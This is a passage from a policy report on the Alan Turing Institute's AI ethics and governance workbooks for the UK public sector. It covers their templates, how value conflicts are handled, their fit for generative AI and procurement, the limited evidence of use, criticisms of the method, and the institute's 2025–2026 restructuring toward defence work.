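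| Safety Self-Assessment and Risk Management | Lead developer, a tester from another team | Before launch and after every major update | Attach test results; name an owner for each open risk |
| Explainability Assurance Management | Designer, class teacher | Before launch and after the first term | Keep the wording that teachers see, and any complaints about it |

An audit depends on the last column, which is easy to neglect. If the parent complained in March, a reviewer could use these entries to find out how the team defined "engaging", who agreed to that definition and whether anyone tested it on students who work on paper. Without the rule about versions, the team could rewrite its first assessment after the complaint without anyone knowing.

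Staff also change jobs, so a log can still list people who have left. The SIA template therefore includes a check on whether the PBG Framework still reflects the real chain of responsibility.

### When principles conflict

The tools are much alike. A project team answers open questions about its own work, writes down the answers and returns to them as the system changes. This creates a lot of paperwork. The diagram by Leslie and colleagues contains nearly twenty entries apart from the log, and some of them stand for two or three governance actions. Because each principle has its own documents, a team can also make promises in one document that conflict with those in another.

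Explainability is especially likely to conflict with other goals. In social care, a full explanation of a risk score could reveal that a neighbour or teacher had reported the family, which the council may have promised to keep confidential. In transport, an engineer who published exactly how traffic lights detect an ambulance would help other drivers to imitate one. Explainability can also conflict with accuracy, if the most accurate model is the hardest to interpret.

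The second sustainability workbook offers a method for handling conflicts between values. The team looks at the conflict from two standpoints in moral philosophy. One judges an action by its consequences, and the other by whether it respects a principle that should hold for everyone. The workbook applies both to a system like the housing model. Faster housing could outweigh the loss of contact between planners and residents if the team considers only consequences. A council might still refuse on principle to give up that contact, whatever the benefits.

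The workbook calls the two standpoints a "procedural scale" for weighing values. In its own example, the standpoints give opposite answers, and the workbook doesn't choose between them. The method helps the team see more clearly what its members disagree about, but the decision has to come from discussion, which should include everyone affected and be sincere and free from coercion. The workbook acknowledges that powerful people often steer real discussions, and suggests training and technical resources for those who have had less access to them.

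Some conflicts over explainability are easier to manage because different people need different explanations. The council could tell the mother which facts raised her score without saying who reported them, and show the full record to an independent reviewer. The PBG Log would be a sensible place to write down who may see what.

### Generative AI and systems from suppliers

The programme covers generative AI in principle. Leslie and colleagues include generating text, sound and images in their definition of an AI system, and mention conversational AI that handles licence approvals and customer service. The first sustainability workbook also warns that people could misuse a powerful "frontier" model to create cybersecurity threats, bioweapons or disinformation.

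The tools suit models that predict or classify one thing. In the SIA, for example, the team has to justify its "target variable", the outcome the model optimises for. A planner who uses a general-purpose chatbot to summarise residents' objections has no such variable to examine. Other questions apply well to chatbots, such as how people might use the system for purposes outside its intended scope, how much human oversight there will be, and whether users will have time to check the results. But neither the SIA template nor the Project Summary Report has a question about invented facts, or about staff who paste confidential text into a prompt. A team would have to add these questions itself. It would also need to decide what counts as a project, since officials may use one assistant for dozens of tasks that affect different people.

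The workbooks give more attention to buyers. The Project Summary Report records which organisations are building the system and which parts or data come from outside suppliers. In the SIA, the team also states whether anyone has assessed the human rights practices of every business in the supply chain. The lifecycle is less helpful to buyers, because the only stage with "procurement" in its name is about obtaining data. The Institute's guide for the Department for Business and Trade includes a separate procurement tool.

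A school that buys the learning platform cannot complete a Data Factsheet unless the company discloses where its training data came from, and the company has the strongest reason to do so before the school signs the contract. The school should therefore go through the templates while it is still comparing products, and use the contract to require the information it needs, including notice of updates. Without that notice, the school could go on relying on an old assessment after the company changes how the platform measures engagement.

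## Who has used the workbooks, and what can be said against them

The templates are free and public, but there is little evidence of how many public bodies have filled them in. There appears to be no public count of people who have taken the course, no published PBG Log from a real project and no independent evaluation. In 2023, Say reported Leslie's view that the guidance was "now widely used", but Leslie was talking about his own 2019 document, not the workbooks.

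The existing evidence comes from pilots, publicity, versions for two departments, and central guidance that the institute advised on. Little of it is about teams using the workbooks on real projects.

### Pilots and publicity

The Alan Turing Institute's website for the workbooks credits Antonella Perini, a research associate, with leading the work to pilot the programme in public bodies, but doesn't name those bodies. The Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission helped with the fairness workbook, which gives its legal passages some authority but doesn't show that either regulator used the templates in an AI project of its own.

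A pilot can show whether civil servants understand an exercise and can finish it in the time allowed. Finding out whether the course changes how they build or buy AI would require comparing their later projects with those of colleagues who hadn't taken it, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Publicity is even weaker evidence. *Turing Institute* (Thomas, 2024) lists the introductory workbook on the Digital Sharing Hub, a resource site, and shows no comments. Canada's Inclusive Design Research Centre has a short summary of the programme by Leslie and his colleagues, and rates its readability as "intermediate". The Turing Institute also ran a one-hour online session for public sector workers on 27 February 2025, advertised as *An Alan Turing Institute workshop on AI Ethics and Governance in Practice*. That is enough time to introduce the programme but not to learn the method.

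### The Department for Business and Trade wants its own guide

The Department for Business and Trade worked with the institute on a version of the workbooks for its own staff, *Process Based Governance in Action*. It is dated October 2023, just before the workbooks' launch. According to the institute, the department's leaders wanted clearer governance of AI because of advice from the Government Internal Audit Agency and recent developments in large language models.

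The guide keeps the six SSAFE-D Principles, the project lifecycle, the log and the Project Summary Report, and recommends the eight workbooks as a companion. It also contains a context-based risk assessment, a procurement tool, a readiness self-assessment and a section on data protection and intellectual property. These suit a department that has to decide whether to adopt a system and may buy it rather than build it. The risk worksheet could be the most useful, because the workbooks leave each team to judge how much scrutiny its project needs. A common worksheet should at least lead teams in the same department to judge risk in similar terms.

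Jason Kitcat, the department's director of digital, data and technology, called the approach "thoughtful, rigorous and rooted in public service values" and hoped that readers would find it useful. His endorsement is good evidence that one department wanted the framework, but it doesn't require teams there to use it or show whether any have completed it.

### The Ministry of Justice tests a relative of the workbooks

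The most specific account of use concerns a different framework, which the Ministry of Justice published on 5 June 2025. The ministry writes in *Principles to Practice* (2025) that its long collaboration with the institute helped to produce both this framework and the workbooks. The ministry is therefore closer to a co-developer than a customer, and its framework shouldn't count as adoption of the workbooks.

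The five principles in The Alan Turing Institute's *SAFE-D Principles* (2025) are sustainability, accountability, fairness, explainability and data responsibility. Safety comes under sustainability, as it did in Leslie's 2019 guidance, alongside security, robustness, reliability and accuracy. The authors also adapted the principles to criminal justice. Fairness, for example, involves balancing the interests of victims, defendants, prisoners, families and staff.

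The bigger change is in the order of the work. The workbooks mostly take one principle at a time, while the ministry has one activity booklet for each phase of a project:

| Phase | Workshop | Other activities |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Identify the relevant principles | Litmus test; stakeholder worksheet |
| Development | Reflect on the principles | Questionnaire; stakeholder worksheet |
| Deployment | Assure that the project upholds them | Questionnaire; stakeholder worksheet |

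This is probably easier for a busy team, because a data scientist testing a model can open one booklet instead of looking through several workbooks. But the step in which teams weigh the principles "based on how they align with project goals" is questionable, because a principle that conflicts with a goal could get a low weight even when the team ought to question the goal.

The ministry has started testing the framework on several projects, including the Violence in Prisons Estimator. This tool estimates how many violent incidents each prisoner is at risk of being involved in over the next year. Prison staff use it with other information to manage safety. Will Miller, the lead data scientist for prison safety, reported that the framework gave his team a structured way to review the tool, and that the documented reviews helped the team reassure partners and plan monitoring.

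This is evidence from a real, high-stakes system, and no one has published anything comparable about the workbooks. But the team assessed its own tool, and the ministry's post gives no example of a problem the review found or a change the team made as a result. The ministry calls the framework "version one" and says it is still learning what works.

### Central guidance covers the same ground

The UK Government has also issued its own guidance, the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (February 2025), which extends earlier advice on generative AI to other kinds of AI. It credits the Alan Turing Institute as one of five academic contributors, along with companies such as Google and Microsoft. The credit shows that officials consulted the institute, but it isn't evidence that they drew on the workbooks.

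The Data and AI Ethics Framework followed in December 2025. According to the UK Government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025), it updates the 2016 Data Ethics Framework and draws on feedback from more than 100 users across government. The institute again advised, and Leslie predicted it would have "a profound and lasting impact". The framework comes with a self-assessment tool for use throughout a project.

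The principles in the three frameworks overlap almost completely, although the matches below are approximate:

| SSAFE-D (workbooks) | SAFE-D (Ministry of Justice) | Data and AI Ethics Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Sustainability | Societal impact; environmental sustainability |
| Safety | Part of sustainability | Safety |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountability |
| Fairness | Fairness | Fairness |
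| Explainability | Explainability | Transparency |
| Data stewardship | Data responsibility | Privacy |

The institute's advice may have had some influence on the addition of safety and privacy to the government's framework, whose 2020 version had only fairness, accountability and transparency. But both are common principles in AI ethics, and officials could have added them without the workbooks.

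The new framework replaces an earlier version, not the workbooks. But the announcement places it in a "coherent suite" with the AI Playbook, a Model for Responsible Innovation and a standard for publishing information about algorithms, and leaves out the workbooks, so a civil servant who started there would not learn that they exist. Many teams will probably use the government's self-assessment tool instead, because it serves a similar purpose and comes from the government itself.

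None of these frameworks is law. A team must comply with equality and data protection law whether or not it uses them, but leaving a template blank is not in itself illegal.

It is reasonable to complain that the workbooks overlap with the government's central tool. In the Government Digital Service's *GDS's user research on AI in government* (2025), teams with live AI services said they needed regular updates on new guidance. They relied on existing processes for data products to check that their services worked as expected. Such teams could easily leave another set of templates unread. The best reply is that the workbooks are a course, while the central tool is for checking a project, and people who have taken the course should give better answers in the check. For this to work, somebody should publish a short table showing which workbook document answers which question in the tool, so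 that conscientious teams don't have to write much the same thing twice.

### Objections to the method

Much of the published criticism that bears on the workbooks is about AI ethics guidance in general. Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) is especially relevant because Leslie drew his values partly from bioethics. Mittelstadt argues that AI developers lack four things that make principles work in medicine: doctors share the aim of helping the patient, belong to a profession with long-established norms, have proven ways to turn principles into practice, and answer to courts and professional bodies.

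The workbooks are largely an attempt to supply the third of these, a way to turn principles into practice, though nobody has yet proved that it works. Mittelstadt's objection is also weaker for public servants than for the private developers who mainly concern him, because public servants have a duty to serve the public and people can challenge their decisions in court. It is stronger for a supplier that trains a model and sells it to a council, because the supplier's staff may never see a workbook.

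**Time and skill.** A small council might have one or two analysts and nobody with training in ethics. The guide for the Department for Business and Trade is more than 160 pages long, and its appendix on bias takes up nearly 40 of them. Leslie and colleagues can fairly reply that the effort should match the risk, so a low-risk project needs only a fraction of this work. But a team needs some expertise to know what it can safely leave out, and small bodies are the least likely to have it. Councils that buy the same product could share much of the work, such as writing questions for the supplier, and each do only the part about its own residents.

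**Engagement.** Mona Sloane and colleagues warn in *Participation is not a design fix for machine learning* (2020) that organisations can use participation to make a system look legitimate without giving participants real power. The workbooks' four levels of involvement partly address this, but a team can justify a low level by pointing to its budget. The Ministry of Justice's experience suggests that the problem arises in practice. It developed its framework in workshops with frontline staff, senior stakeholders and its network of Data Ethics Champions. Its account doesn't mention prisoners or their families, though a tool like the Violence in Prisons Estimator affects them most.

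The team that wants to launch a system also judges whether the system is acceptable, and faces no penalty under the framework if it judges badly. The SAFE-D booklet acknowledges that principles guide choices but "do not restrict or limit them". The reply is that other institutions impose the limits, and can do so more easily if there is a record to inspect. This is partly right, because an internal auditor who asks for a PBG Log will learn more than one who asks a manager whether the project was ethical. But somebody has to ask, and the workbooks don't appoint anyone to do so. Departments could fix this without new legislation by withholding money for a high-risk system until someone outside the team has read the log.

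This last objection seems the most serious. More time or better facilitators would improve an honest assessment, but they would help little if the team had already decided to launch.

### An institute accused of too much ethics

Other critics have attacked the institute behind the workbooks. An essay on Muffett's blog, *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), accuses it of missing the rise of large language models while it restated well-known problems such as the risks of facial recognition. The essay quotes an unnamed member of staff as saying that the public policy programmes have "some of the wooliest outputs imaginable". Alex Chalmers wrote in UnHerd (2025) that the institute "often seemed to get lost in highly politicized ethics debates". UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025) reports that the Centre for British Progress argued that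 the institute had spread itself too thin across health, the environment and ethics, and should be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up".

None of these criticisms mentions the workbooks, but the workbooks came out of the public policy programme, and some of the criticisms apply to them. The templates suit predictive models much better than chatbots, even though the workbooks launched a year after ChatGPT. The charge of woolliness applies to the method for weighing values, which can end without an answer, but not to the fairness workbook, which requires a team to choose a fairness measure and defend it.

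The essay's example of more practical work is a tool from Canada's Vector Institute that finds and removes bias in training data. Such tools are useful, but even with cleaner data, the hospital administrators in the fairness workbook might not have realized that they were predicting the wrong thing.

### The turn to defence

The government largely sided with the critics. *Minister demands defence-led overhaul of leading AI institute* (Milmo, July 2025) reported that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had told the institute to prioritise defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", meaning AI that the country controls itself. In August the institute agreed to "step up" this work (Times Higher Education, *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*, 2025). A spokesperson said it would "close, complete or spin out" many projects that did not fit (The Stack, *Turing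 Institute lines up with UK gov’s defence, security and sovereignty AI*). About 50 of its more than 400 employees learned that their jobs were at risk, and the chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned in September (Civil Society, *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure*, citing the Guardian for the figures).

Some people objected that the country would lose a source of independent advice. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, did not object to some defence work. But he told Times Higher Education that making it almost the institute's only business was "a perversion" of the original mission (*UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, 2025). He wanted the institute to advise the government on matters such as ethical regulation. A member of staff called a single focus "too narrow". According to the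 same article, the institute's leaders allegedly told staff that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body that includes EPSRC, confirmed the new direction in 2026. Its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* recognised the institute's scientific excellence but found its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The review panel recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. In October, Stan (2026), in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*, reported that George Williamson, the new chief executive, had made "national resilience" the main focus. By 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) had reported that a review found "positive progress". This is good news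 for the institute's survival, but it doesn't guarantee money for ethics training under a defence mission.

### Who looks after the workbooks now

It is not publicly clear whether the team behind the workbooks still exists. Both co-directors of the Public Policy Programme had left by September 2025, when a member of the House of Lords asked the government about the programme's possible closure. The minister, Patrick Vallance, neither confirmed nor denied the closure and said the institute was handling its own reorganisation (Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reproduces the exchange). Leslie was still using his title as the institute's director of ethics in December 2025, when he endorsed the government's new framework.

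The workbooks' website is still online with a 2026 copyright notice, but this is weak evidence of upkeep because many sites update the year automatically. The institute calls the workbooks "living documents" and invites feedback, so someone needs to read that feedback and revise the workbooks. The templates need new questions about chatbots, and the passage on the equality duty needs a correction.

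The government's own framework may not be a dependable alternative. The people who wrote it planned to update it in the first half of 2026, but in July Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* (2026) reported that the government would break up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where they worked.

If the institute stops maintaining the workbooks, a department or a group of councils could update the material. Leslie and colleagues released the website's content under Creative Commons terms that let anyone adapt it if they credit the source and share the result on the same terms.
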